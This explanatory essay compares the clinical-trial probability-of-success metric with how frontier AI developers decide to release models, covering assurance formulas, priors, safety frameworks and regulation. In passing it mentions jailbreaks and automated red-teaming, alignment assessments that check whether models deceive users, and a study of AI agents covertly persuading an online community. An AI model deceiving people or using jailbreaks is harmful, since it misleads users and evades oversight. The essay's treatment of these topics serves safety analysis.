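# Probability of success as a criterion for releasing frontier AI models: what the clinical-trial metric measures and where its prior assumptions fail

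## How drug trials and AI releases are decided

Drug companies calculate a clinical trial's probability of success before they commit money and patients to it. This is the chance that the trial will meet a goal set in advance, averaged over the range of effects the company thinks the drug might have, from none to very large. A high probability favours running the trial, and a low one favours redesigning it or dropping the drug. Companies that train large AI models face a roughly similar decision. They test a new model, judge how much harm it could do, and then release it, restrict it or hold it back. Whether the probability of success could help them depends on how each kind of decision works in practice, including who makes it and who can overrule it.

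### Sponsors, regulators and trial phases

The sponsor of a drug trial is the company or institution that runs the trial and seeks approval for the drug. The regulator is the public agency that decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor files one application before first giving an experimental drug to people and another to seek permission to sell it.

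The trials come in between, usually in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses they tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease to look for signs that it works and to settle the dose. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the regulator bases its decision mainly on those results. Monitoring continues after approval because a harm that affects one patient in fifty thousand will probably not show up in a trial of three thousand.

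*Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which only 9.6% of the drugs in Phase I went on to win FDA approval between 2006 and 2015. Partly for this reason, sponsors keep early trials small, which costs less and exposes fewer people to a drug that will probably fail.

After each phase, the sponsor makes a go or no-go decision. A "go" commits it to paying for the next, larger trial, recruiting patients and waiting, often for years, for the results. If the sponsor was too optimistic, the next trial will usually show it, and the drug still cannot be sold without the regulator's approval.

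Abellan and colleagues work through such a decision for a drug against mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, in an example based on a real case. The trials measure the change in a standard score of memory and thinking after 24 weeks. The smallest improvement over the comparison group that would matter to patients is two points. The sponsor first defines success at the end of Phase III as a statistically significant benefit, together with a probability above 80% that the true benefit exceeds two points. Once the Phase II data are in, it calculates the chance that a Phase III trial would meet that standard. It goes ahead if the chance is above 70%, stops if it is below 30%, and reconsiders if it is in between. Abellan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a practical drawback, because the sponsor needs at least a rough design for Phase III before Phase II begins. The 70% and 30% thresholds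 are choices that reflect how much risk the team will bear and how much money the decision releases.

### The statistics in one small example

A trial of 20 people can illustrate the terms behind such a rule. Suppose that half of all patients with some illness recover within a month without treatment, and that a sponsor gives a new drug to 20 patients with the illness. (This example leaves out the comparison group that a real Phase III trial would have, to keep the arithmetic short.) The sponsor announces beforehand that the trial will count as a success if at least 15 recover (the success criterion).

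A hypothesis test assumes that the drug does nothing, which is called the null hypothesis, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Under this assumption, each patient has an even chance of recovery, and 15 or more of the 20 will recover about 2.1% of the time. A useless drug passes in those cases, so 2.1% is the trial's false-positive rate, or type I error rate. This is the chance that a useless drug will pass, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a drug that has passed is useless.

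Power is the chance that a trial meets its criterion if the drug has a particular effect. If the drug raises the recovery rate to 80%, the trial succeeds about 80% of the time. If the drug raises the rate only to 70%, the same trial's power falls to about 42%, so a power figure means little without the assumed effect.

Neither number tells the sponsor how likely the drug is to work. For that it needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths that it holds before the data come in. Say that the sponsor, judging from similar compounds, gives a 30% chance that the drug works, with a recovery rate of 80%, and a 70% chance that it does nothing. The trial runs and exactly 15 patients recover. The likelihood measures how well each possibility accounts for that result. Fifteen recoveries have a probability of about 17.5% if the drug works and about 1.5% if it does not. Bayes' theorem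 combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the sponsor's revised belief:

P(works, given 15 recoveries) = (0.30 × 0.175) / (0.30 × 0.175 + 0.70 × 0.015) ≈ 0.83

A more doubtful sponsor who started at 10% would end at about 57% after the same 15 recoveries. Because the trial was small, the result still depends heavily on the prior.

The first sponsor can also use its prior to forecast the trial's result before the trial starts. The prior gives the drug a 0.30 probability of working, in which case the trial succeeds about 80.4% of the time, and a 0.70 probability of doing nothing, in which case the trial wrongly succeeds about 2.1% of the time. The overall chance of meeting the criterion is 0.30 × 0.804 + 0.70 × 0.021, or about 26%. This is the simplest form of probability of success. It is well below the trial's 80% power because the sponsor thinks the drug probably doesn't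 work.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the customary standards as a type I error rate of no more than 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour, and power of 80% or 90%. For trials that use a prior in their analysis, it describes a success criterion of the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the true size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the probability threshold for success. A sponsor can choose c to keep the type I error rate at the customary level. If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the sponsor can instead interpret the posterior probability directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability that the drug does not work. The guidance is a non-binding draft, but priors are already used in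 practice. The Phase III analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection of the gut, formally included data from an earlier Phase II trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

How a prior is treated depends on what it is used for. When a sponsor forecasts its own trial to decide whether to go ahead, an overly optimistic prior mostly costs the sponsor money, though it also takes up patients' time and exposes them to some risk. A prior used in the analysis that supports an approval affects everyone who later takes the drug. For that analysis, the FDA wants the sponsor to set out the full prior in the trial's protocol, justify it, and simulate what would happen if it were wrong.

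### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In late 2026, the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No law divides their testing into phases. Each company follows a safety framework it wrote, and Anthropic's describes in some detail how the company makes release decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, names capabilities that should trigger stronger precautions. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists in developing new weapons of this kind. The policy also covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry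 out catastrophic sabotage, and systems that could automate the work of large research teams. Capability evaluations estimate how close a model is to these thresholds.

Other tests cover the safeguards around the model. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack their own system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants together. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Alignment assessments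 examine the model's own behavior, such as whether it deceives its users or works against them.

Anthropic compiles this evidence in a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only employees use, so its timing is not tied to individual releases. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For each kind of catastrophe, the risk report must describe the evidence, the precautions and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

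Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states how likely its main claims are in words. It rates as "very unlikely" the possibility that the company has failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims across most situations. Four lines of argument support this rating. Earlier Anthropic models suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training processes that the company designed to produce bad behaviour make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how the company trained the models in question. The alignment assessment of these models also supports the conclusion. In statistical terms, the first three lines serve as a prior, because they concern what one should expect before testing these particular models, and the fourth is the data.

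Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outside reviewers comment on some reports, but they have no veto under the policy.

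This policy is looser than its predecessors on one point. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The company also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for "a strong argument" instead. A drug sponsor has to name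 its success criterion before the trial, and the probability of success cannot be calculated without one.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both tie safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability and leave the release decision to bodies inside each company.

A company can also decide on its own to wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay on safety grounds, but reports differ on what was delayed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company is putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced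 models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also writes of a release.

### What governments can do about a release

No US statute requires a developer to obtain approval before it releases a model, but the government has restricted releases by other means. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto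 AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events and describes the result as de facto licensing.

Three bills now before Congress would give such powers a legal basis. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Under a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models,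 but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Some of the pressure to regulate AI comes from the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast AI may take over its own development. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

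The European Union has stronger legal powers, but they do not include approving models before release. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

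An AI developer's decision to release a model combines two decisions that are separate in drug development. The company relies on its own evidence and expectations, as a drug sponsor does when deciding whether to proceed to the next trial, but the consequences are closer to those of an approval because the public gets the product. An overly optimistic sponsor still has to get its drug through the next trial and then FDA review, whereas an overly optimistic AI developer may face an export-control order or a Commission inquiry but doesn't have to pass any further test before releasing its model.

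### Has anyone tried the metric on AI?

No AI laboratory, regulator or researcher is known to have calculated a probability of success for releasing a model, or to have proposed that developers should. The literature on this metric developed around drugs, where sponsors can count past trials and regulators agree on what counts as success. The closest example in Anthropic's published material is from February, when the company set its red-teaming goal and wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of reaching it. That is a forecast of whether a test will succeed, but it gives no number and concerns a research project rather than a release.

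A developer could go further by fixing in advance the results a model must achieve, writing down what it believes about the model before testing, and publishing the probability that the model will pass. The calculation would be the same as for the 20 patients. It is unclear whether a company, a regulator or the public should give that probability any weight when deciding about a release, because the developer supplies the prior and nobody has yet seen the harms in question.

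## What probability of success measures

The sponsor of the 20-patient trial arrived at the 26% forecast by assuming that the drug either raised the recovery rate to 80% or did nothing. Real sponsors usually spread their prior over a range of effects, because a drug might help a little, help a lot or do some harm. The calculation is the same, except that an integral replaces the two-term sum.

### Power averaged over a prior

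In its most common form, the probability of success (PoS) is

PoS = ∫ Pr(S | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here θ is the drug's unknown true effect, and S is the event that the trial meets its success criterion. Pr(S | θ) is the probability of S if the true effect is θ, which is the trial's power at that effect. The prior, π(θ), is the weight the sponsor gives each possible effect before the trial. The integral averages the trial's power over all possible effects, using these weights. If the sponsor were certain of the effect, the formula would give the power at that effect.

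For an AI model release, θ might be how often the model gives dangerous help in real use, and S might be the model passing an evaluation.

The formula takes S as given. *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Ren and Oakley, 2013) stresses that someone outside the calculation, such as a regulator, decides what counts as a successful trial, and that the prior is used only to calculate how likely such a trial is. Two figures for the same drug can therefore differ because they use different definitions of success. *Conditional power, predictive power and probability of success in clinical trials* (Kundu, Samanta and Mondal, 2021) distinguishes "trial success", a statistically significant result, from "clinical success", an estimated effect larger than some threshold that matters to patients.

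For many realistic trials the integral has no closed-form solution, so statisticians estimate it by simulation. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) does this for treatments whose benefit appears only after a delay. The computer draws a true effect from the prior, simulates a trial of a drug with that effect, and records whether the trial succeeds. After many repetitions, the share of trials that succeeded approximates the probability of success.

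### From 1986 to 2005

David Spiegelhalter and Laurence Freedman brought the idea to clinical trials in 1986, in a paper on choosing a trial's size from doctors' subjective opinions. They proposed using those opinions as a prior and averaging the trial's power over it. Their hybrid approach used the prior to plan the trial and a conventional significance test to analyse the results. J. F. Crook and I. J. Good had already used much the same average, which they called "strength", in a 1982 paper on tables of counts.

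Anthony O'Hagan and John Stevens applied the method in 2001 to trials that measure whether a treatment is worth its cost, and named the result "assurance". In 2005, they and Michael Campbell extended it to two-sided tests, to trials meant to show that two treatments are about equally good, and to priors that give no convenient formula. Most later authors cite one of these two papers.

The definition changed along with the name. Spiegelhalter and Freedman had proposed counting a trial as successful only if it correctly found the new treatment superior, though they also discussed the simpler average. Assurance counts every significant result as a success, even if the result is wrong.

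### Joint, conditional and marginal versions

*A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found twelve names in the literature for assurance alone, some of which were also used for other quantities. The underlying ideas reduce to three, shown here for the 20-patient trial and the sponsor who gave the drug a 30% chance of working.

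| Version | What it measures | 20-patient trial | Some other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Chance that the trial succeeds and the drug works | 24% | prior-adjusted power, expected power |
| Conditional | Chance that the trial succeeds if the drug works | 80% | conditional expected power, expected power |
| Marginal | Chance that the trial succeeds, whether or not the drug works | 26% | assurance, average power, expected power |

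"Expected power" has meant all three, so anyone quoting a figure under that name needs to give the formula too.

With a continuous range of effects, "works" needs a boundary. Kunzmann and colleagues use the smallest effect that would matter to patients, written δ (delta) here. The joint version is the same integral as before, but it starts at δ and ignores everything below:

joint PoS = ∫ Pr(S | θ) π(θ) dθ, taken over θ ≥ δ only

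Dividing this by the prior probability that θ is at least δ gives the conditional version. The joint version can therefore never exceed that prior probability, however good the trial. The marginal version runs over all values of θ, and Kunzmann and colleagues split it into three parts:

marginal PoS = Pr(S and θ ≥ δ) + Pr(S and 0 < θ < δ) + Pr(S and θ ≤ 0)

Assurance is the total probability of success, where "success" includes true successes, significant results for drugs whose real effect is too small to matter, and false positives.

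Kunzmann and colleagues think the appropriate version depends on who is using it. The marginal version suits a drug company with a short horizon, which might care only about getting a significant result so that it can sell the drug, whether or not the drug works. A regulator would lean towards the joint version, as would a company that worries about having to withdraw an ineffective drug years later. Kunzmann and colleagues also prefer the joint version. If an AI developer used the marginal version to decide on its own release, a dangerous model that passed its evaluations would count as a success.

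How much the choice matters depends on the prior. Kunzmann and colleagues calculated the three parts for a range of priors and found that false positives usually contribute almost nothing, because a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the significance test and the prior gives useless drugs only part of the weight. Irrelevant effects can contribute a lot if much of the prior lies between zero and δ. False positives become important when the sponsor thinks the drug is unlikely to work. In the 20-patient trial, the doubtful sponsor who gave the drug a 10% chance of working would calculate a probability of success of about 9.9%, and nearly a fifth of that would come from false positives.

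### Why 90% power can mean a 72% chance of success

If the trial's estimate and the prior both follow normal distributions, a table of the normal distribution is enough to calculate the marginal probability of success. Suppose a sponsor designs a trial with 90% power at the effect it expects, using the customary one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The sponsor's prior is centred on that effect and carries as much information as a trial a quarter of the size.

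Effects and estimates here are in units of the planned trial's standard error, which is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true effect. The result is significant if the estimate is above 1.96. Estimates vary around the true effect with a standard deviation of 1, so a 90% chance of a significant result requires a true effect 1.28 above that threshold, or 3.24, which is the effect the sponsor assumed.

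A trial a quarter of the size has a standard error twice as large, so the prior has a standard deviation of 2. Before the trial, the sponsor is uncertain about the estimate for two separate reasons. The true effect may differ from 3.24, which contributes a variance of 2² = 4, and chance will move the estimate away from the true effect, which contributes a variance of 1. The variances add up to 5. The sponsor's forecast for the estimate is therefore a normal distribution with mean 3.24 and standard deviation √5, or about 2.24, and the probability of success is the part of it above 1.96:

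PoS = Φ((3.24 − 1.96) / √5) = Φ(0.573) ≈ 0.72

Kundu and colleagues give the general formula for probability of success as Φ((m − kγ) / √(s² + k²)), where m and s are the prior's mean and standard deviation, k is the trial's standard error, and γ is the critical value, here 1.96. Φ (phi) is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

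The average falls below 90% even though the prior is symmetrical, because power can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall by much more. If the true effect is one prior standard deviation better than expected, power rises from 90% to almost 100%. If it is one standard deviation worse, power drops to about 24%.

A larger trial helps less than one might think. Doubling the number of patients raises the probability of success to about 81%. Four times as many patients give 86%, and ten times as many give 90%. As the trial grows, its standard error k shrinks towards zero, the terms containing k disappear, and the formula becomes

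Φ(3.24 / 2) = Φ(1.62) ≈ 0.95

This is just the prior probability that the true effect is above zero. The sponsor began with a 5% probability that the drug doesn't work, and even an enormous trial could only reveal whether it does. In Ren and Oakley's words, "we cannot 'beat the prior'". Power has no such ceiling, and with four times the patients it is already practically 100% at the assumed effect.

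Suppose the smallest effect worth having in this example is half the effect the sponsor expects, or 1.62 on this scale. The split described by Kunzmann and colleagues then divides the 72% into about 69 percentage points of true successes, 2.8 points of significant results for drugs with too small an effect, and 0.04 points of false positives. Requiring the estimated effect to exceed 1.62 would not remove the 2.8 points, because every significant estimate is already above 1.96. Kundu and colleagues' "clinical success" sets a standard for the estimated effect, whereas the joint version sets one for the true effect, which the trial never observes directly.

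The average of 72% also hides wide variation. Under this prior, the trial's true power has an even chance of being above 90% and about a one-in-four chance of being below 50%. Rufibach (2023), a statistician at the drug company Roche, shows in the talk *Assurance in drug development* that such a spread is typical. When the planned trial carries more information than the prior, as it usually does, the power values cluster near 0 and 1. Rufibach asks whether it makes sense to summarise such a distribution in one number. Kunzmann and colleagues found the same problem in a cancer-type survival trial. With 218 patients, the trial had a conditional probability of success of 80%, yet the chance that its power was below 50% was roughly one in five. Guaranteeing 80% power for every effect large enough to matter would have taken 3,140 patients.

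The spread of the prior affects the probability of success in a way that can mislead. Rufibach considers a Phase III trial that measures the hazard ratio, the rate of deaths or other events on the new drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. If Phase II gave a good estimate of 0.70 from 50 events, the probability of success is 70%. If the same estimate came from 200 events, it is 81%. The effect reverses when the prior's centre falls short of what the trial needs for significance. Then 50 earlier events give 37%, and 200 give 29%. A sponsor with disappointing Phase II results thus gets a higher figure from less data, because a wider prior puts more probability on effects large enough for the trial to succeed. For this reason, Rufibach warns against using the metric to choose the size of a Phase II trial.

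### Scoring a correct decision either way

All three versions treat a failed trial as a failure, even when the drug is useless and the trial has correctly shown it. De Santis, Gubbiotti and Mariani (2025), in *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility*, propose counting such a trial as a success. Their score, which they call u-PoS, is the chance that the trial reaches the correct conclusion, whichever that is:

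u-PoS = Pr(no benefit) × Pr(trial finds none | no benefit) + Pr(benefit) × Pr(trial finds it | benefit)

Each conditional chance is an average over the corresponding part of the prior. The formula can be derived from decision theory by assigning 1 to a correct conclusion and 0 to a wrong one, then taking the expected value. For the 20-patient trial, it gives 0.70 × 0.979 + 0.30 × 0.804, or about 93%, compared with a marginal probability of 26%. For the trial with 90% power, it gives 77% instead of 72%.

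The proposal fixes two defects in assurance. It counts false positives against the trial rather than for it, and it removes the ceiling, because a large enough trial will almost always give the right answer, whatever the prior.

De Santis and colleagues apply the score to a hypothetical trial comparing bypass surgery with a less invasive way of reopening blocked heart arteries in patients with diabetes. One of their priors puts three-quarters of its weight on effects clustered around zero and gives a 38% chance that surgery has no benefit. With 500 events, the marginal probability of success is 38% and the chance of a correct decision is 76%. The trial needs 2,531 events to reach 80% of the maximum attainable assurance, but only 865 to reach 80% of the maximum attainable u-PoS.

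The smaller trial is only partly a gain in efficiency. A test with a 2.5% false-positive rate correctly rejects at least 97.5% of useless drugs at any trial size, so when a sponsor doubts its drug, correct rejections add a lot to u-PoS even with only a few patients. In the 20-patient example, rejecting every drug without a trial would be correct 70% of the time. A high u-PoS may therefore reflect an informative trial or just a lopsided prior, and it is a poor guide to whether the product will pass. A sponsor deciding whether to invest would still want to know the joint probability.

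De Santis and colleagues also point out that their scoring treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Different parties could choose their own weights instead, but the result might no longer be directly interpretable as a probability. Equal weighting is hard to defend for an AI release, at least when one mistake could contribute to a biological weapon and the other would delay a product.

### The design prior and the analysis prior

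The calculations so far use a design prior, which serves only to forecast the trial. The trial's success is then judged from its data alone. An analysis prior is combined with the trial's data in the final analysis, using Bayes' theorem. A sponsor can put everything it believes into a design prior, as Ren and Oakley argue, but a regulator may not accept the same beliefs in an analysis prior.

For example, suppose the sponsor of the 90%-power trial also uses its optimistic prior in the analysis, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. The prior now counts as favourable evidence, so the estimate needs to exceed only 1.38 standard errors instead of 1.96. The probability of success rises from 72% to 80% with no extra patients, but the chance that a useless drug passes also rises, from 2.5% to about 8.4%.

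*A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination* (Pan and Banerjee, 2021) gives a formula for the probability of success with separate terms for the design prior and the analysis prior, and shows what can go wrong when one prior serves as both. If that prior is very vague, the probability of success settles near 50%, and adding patients doesn't raise it. If it is extremely precise, it overwhelms the data, and the trial always or never succeeds depending on whether the prior's centre is above or below the threshold. The paper's remedy is to use a different prior for each purpose. When the design prior is concentrated on one effect and the analysis prior carries no information, the formula reduces to ordinary power.

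The FDA's draft guidance adopts the same distinction. It calls the marginal version "Bayesian power" and recommends it for trials that the agency and the sponsor have agreed not to hold to a fixed type I error rate. The protocol has one analysis prior, but the agency expects forecasts to use a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. Each simulation draws the true effects from a design prior, then analyses the simulated trial with the analysis prior. Repeating this with several design priors shows how often the trial would reach a wrong conclusion if the sponsor's beliefs were mistaken. Sponsors must also make their computations open enough for the agency to review, as Ji notes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

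Under the guidance, a design prior may also cover only effective treatments. The resulting Bayesian power is the conditional version, which will be higher than the marginal figure for the same trial. A reader who sees only a Bayesian power of 85% cannot tell whether the sponsor considered the possibility that the drug does nothing.

The agency announced the draft in the Federal Register (2026) on January 12 and requested comments by March 13, before it started on a final version. In June, *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still described the guidance as a draft, and no final version appears to have come out since.

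### Three figures it resembles

People who see a probability of success for the first time often ask why it is lower than the power. According to Rufibach, it will be lower for any symmetric prior with a single peak if the power at the prior's centre is above 50%. In the talk, Rufibach advises, "Do not compare assurance to power!" Decision-makers used to seeing power of 80% or 90% have to learn a new scale. A trial with 90% power and a 72% probability of success would only just clear the 70% threshold that Abellan and colleagues used in their Alzheimer's example.

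Applying the old thresholds to the new figure can do harm. Kunzmann and colleagues describe a sponsor who gives its drug a 51% chance of having a relevant effect. If the trial has an 80% chance of succeeding when the effect is relevant, the joint probability of success is 41%. If the sponsor insists on 50%, it has to raise that conditional probability above 98%, which takes an extremely large trial. It would then expose the additional patients to a drug that it thinks has about an even chance of being ineffective.

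The probability of success also differs from the posterior probability that the drug works. For the 20-patient trial, the sponsor starts with a 30% belief in the drug and a 26% forecast that the trial will succeed. If all it learns is that the trial did succeed, its belief in the drug rises to the joint probability divided by the marginal one:

Pr(works | success) = 0.241 / 0.256 ≈ 0.94

The 26% is the probability that the trial will succeed, and the 94% is the probability that the drug works if the trial does succeed. (If the sponsor knows that exactly 15 patients recovered, the weakest result that still counts as a success, the probability that the drug works is the 83% calculated earlier.) The FDA guidance recommends also reporting the 94% figure, under the name "probability of a correct decision". Unlike u-PoS, it covers only the trials that concluded in the drug's favour.

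Partial results also change the forecast. Kundu and colleagues use the term "predictive power of success" only for a forecast made partway through a trial, when the sponsor can combine its prior with the interim data. In Rufibach's hazard-ratio example, the probability of success rises from 70% to 80% when the sponsor learns only that the trial has passed an interim check, which means the new drug is not doing worse than the comparison treatment so far.

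A probability of success is one sponsor's estimate for one planned trial, whereas an industry success rate summarizes past outcomes. The 9.6% rate from Phase I to approval, for example, covers many companies' drugs over a decade, across several trials each. A sponsor may start from the industry's record when setting its prior, but two sponsors with the same drug and trial design can still choose different priors and so publish different probabilities of success, without either making an arithmetic error.

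## Passing a safety evaluation and being safe

To calculate a probability of success, a sponsor needs an unknown quantity, a study with a success criterion, and a prior. In drug development, everyone involved knows roughly what these are. An AI developer would have to choose them, and those choices affect how informative the result is about a release.

### Translating the terms

| Term | Drug trial | AI release |
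|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The drug's true effect on patients | How often the model, with its safeguards, would contribute to serious harm in real use |
| Study | The next trial | The evaluations before release |
| Success criterion | A result set in advance, such as a statistically significant benefit | A result set in advance that counts as a pass |
| Prior | The sponsor's belief about the drug before the trial | The developer's belief about the model before the evaluations |
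| Who has to accept the criterion | The regulator | Usually only the developer |

The unknown quantity describes a whole product, and one trained model can be part of several products. Anthropic, for example, offers a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone confident that Fable 5 is safe has no particular reason to be as confident about Mythos 5. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise separates tests of a base model, which are fairly standard, from tests of a finished product, which depend entirely on what people use it for.

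The study is harder to translate to AI because of its timing. Drug sponsors forecast a trial they have not yet run, often to decide whether to start Phase III, as the trial consultancy Berry Consultants notes. An AI developer deciding on a release normally has its evaluation results already. Once a model has passed, the developer needs the posterior probability that the model is safe, not the probability that it would pass. The forecast is useful earlier, for instance when the developer decides whether to pay for a long evaluation or commit to a launch date.

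The developer could instead treat the release as the study and define success as, say, six months without a serious incident. The forecast would then come at the right time, but everyone the model could affect would be a participant in the study.

### An argument in five premises

An argument for releasing models on the strength of this metric would need something like the following premises:

1. Releasing a model is like starting a clinical trial.
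2. Passing the evaluations is what success means for a release.
3. A pass tracks safety, so that safe models pass much more often than unsafe ones.
4. The developer's prior states what is known about the model.
5. The threshold for going ahead suits the people who would bear the loss if the model turned out to be dangerous.

If all five premises were true, a release with a high probability of success would be about as defensible as a Phase III trial with a high one. The argument needs all five. For example, an honest, well-informed prior helps little if the evaluation passes almost any model. The premises about the prior and the threshold depend on the developer's evidence and on whose losses count. The other three can fail even if the developer is honest and has excellent judgement.

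### Is a release like the start of a trial?

Some developers already use the vocabulary of drug trials. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has senior leadership review the report on a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Politicians have instead compared releasing a model to approving a drug. Tech Jack Solutions reports that before the executive order of June 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that companies should release AI models once they are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Approval comes after the trials, while drug developers make a go/no-go decision before a trial starts.

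Hassett's comparison fits a general release better. People who join a trial know that the drug is experimental and agree to take it. Doctors monitor them, and the sponsor can stop the trial if too many are harmed. A public release has neither these protections nor a later decision by a regulator, and the people at risk include many who never use the model and have not agreed to the risk, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

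Researchers sometimes run experiments on people without their individual consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) accepts that this may be justifiable when the public interest is at stake, and lists substitutes, including consent from a group or community, public notices, or a waiver from an independent ethics board. A developer can easily publish a notice, but has no equivalent ethics board to apply to. Even individual consent might not be enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) studies the messages from a discontinued experiment in which AI agents covertly tried to persuade members of an online community. It argues that the usual rules for research on people, which emphasise individual consent, may overlook harm to a community as a whole.

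The developer's best reply is that it doesn't have to release a model to everyone at once. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, the last step before broad deployment in health care is often a clinical pilot, a staged rollout or a silent shadow trial, in which the system runs alongside normal care without influencing it. Developers sometimes release general-purpose models in stages too. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) describes that model's launch as a "phased, trust-gated rollout". A small first stage with willing users resembles a trial in most of the relevant ways, as long as the developer can withdraw the model afterwards, which it cannot do once the public has been able to download the weights. The probability of success would also be useful here, as the chance that the first stage will meet the conditions for starting the second.

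This reply works only if the first stage tests what is in doubt. A silent shadow trial does this well when the question is how accurate a system is with ordinary patients. Early access for trusted partners is less informative about misuse, because the developer picked partners who were unlikely to misuse the model. Anthropic's partners also have Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so their experience is little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards will stop a determined attacker. A trial protocol states who may enrol, which lets outsiders judge how far the results apply to other patients. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the US government's early-access scheme, set up by the June executive order, has no published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

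So the comparison with starting a trial is reasonable for a limited, reversible first stage with its own success criterion, but poor for a general release.

### What counts as a pass

Developers sometimes release models that exceed their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level and that OpenAI was releasing it that day with much stronger protections.

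This may well have been the right decision, but it complicates the success criterion. A model now passes if it is below the threshold, or above it with good enough safeguards. Whether the most capable models pass therefore depends almost entirely on what "good enough" means. To calculate a probability of success, a developer would have to define that before testing.

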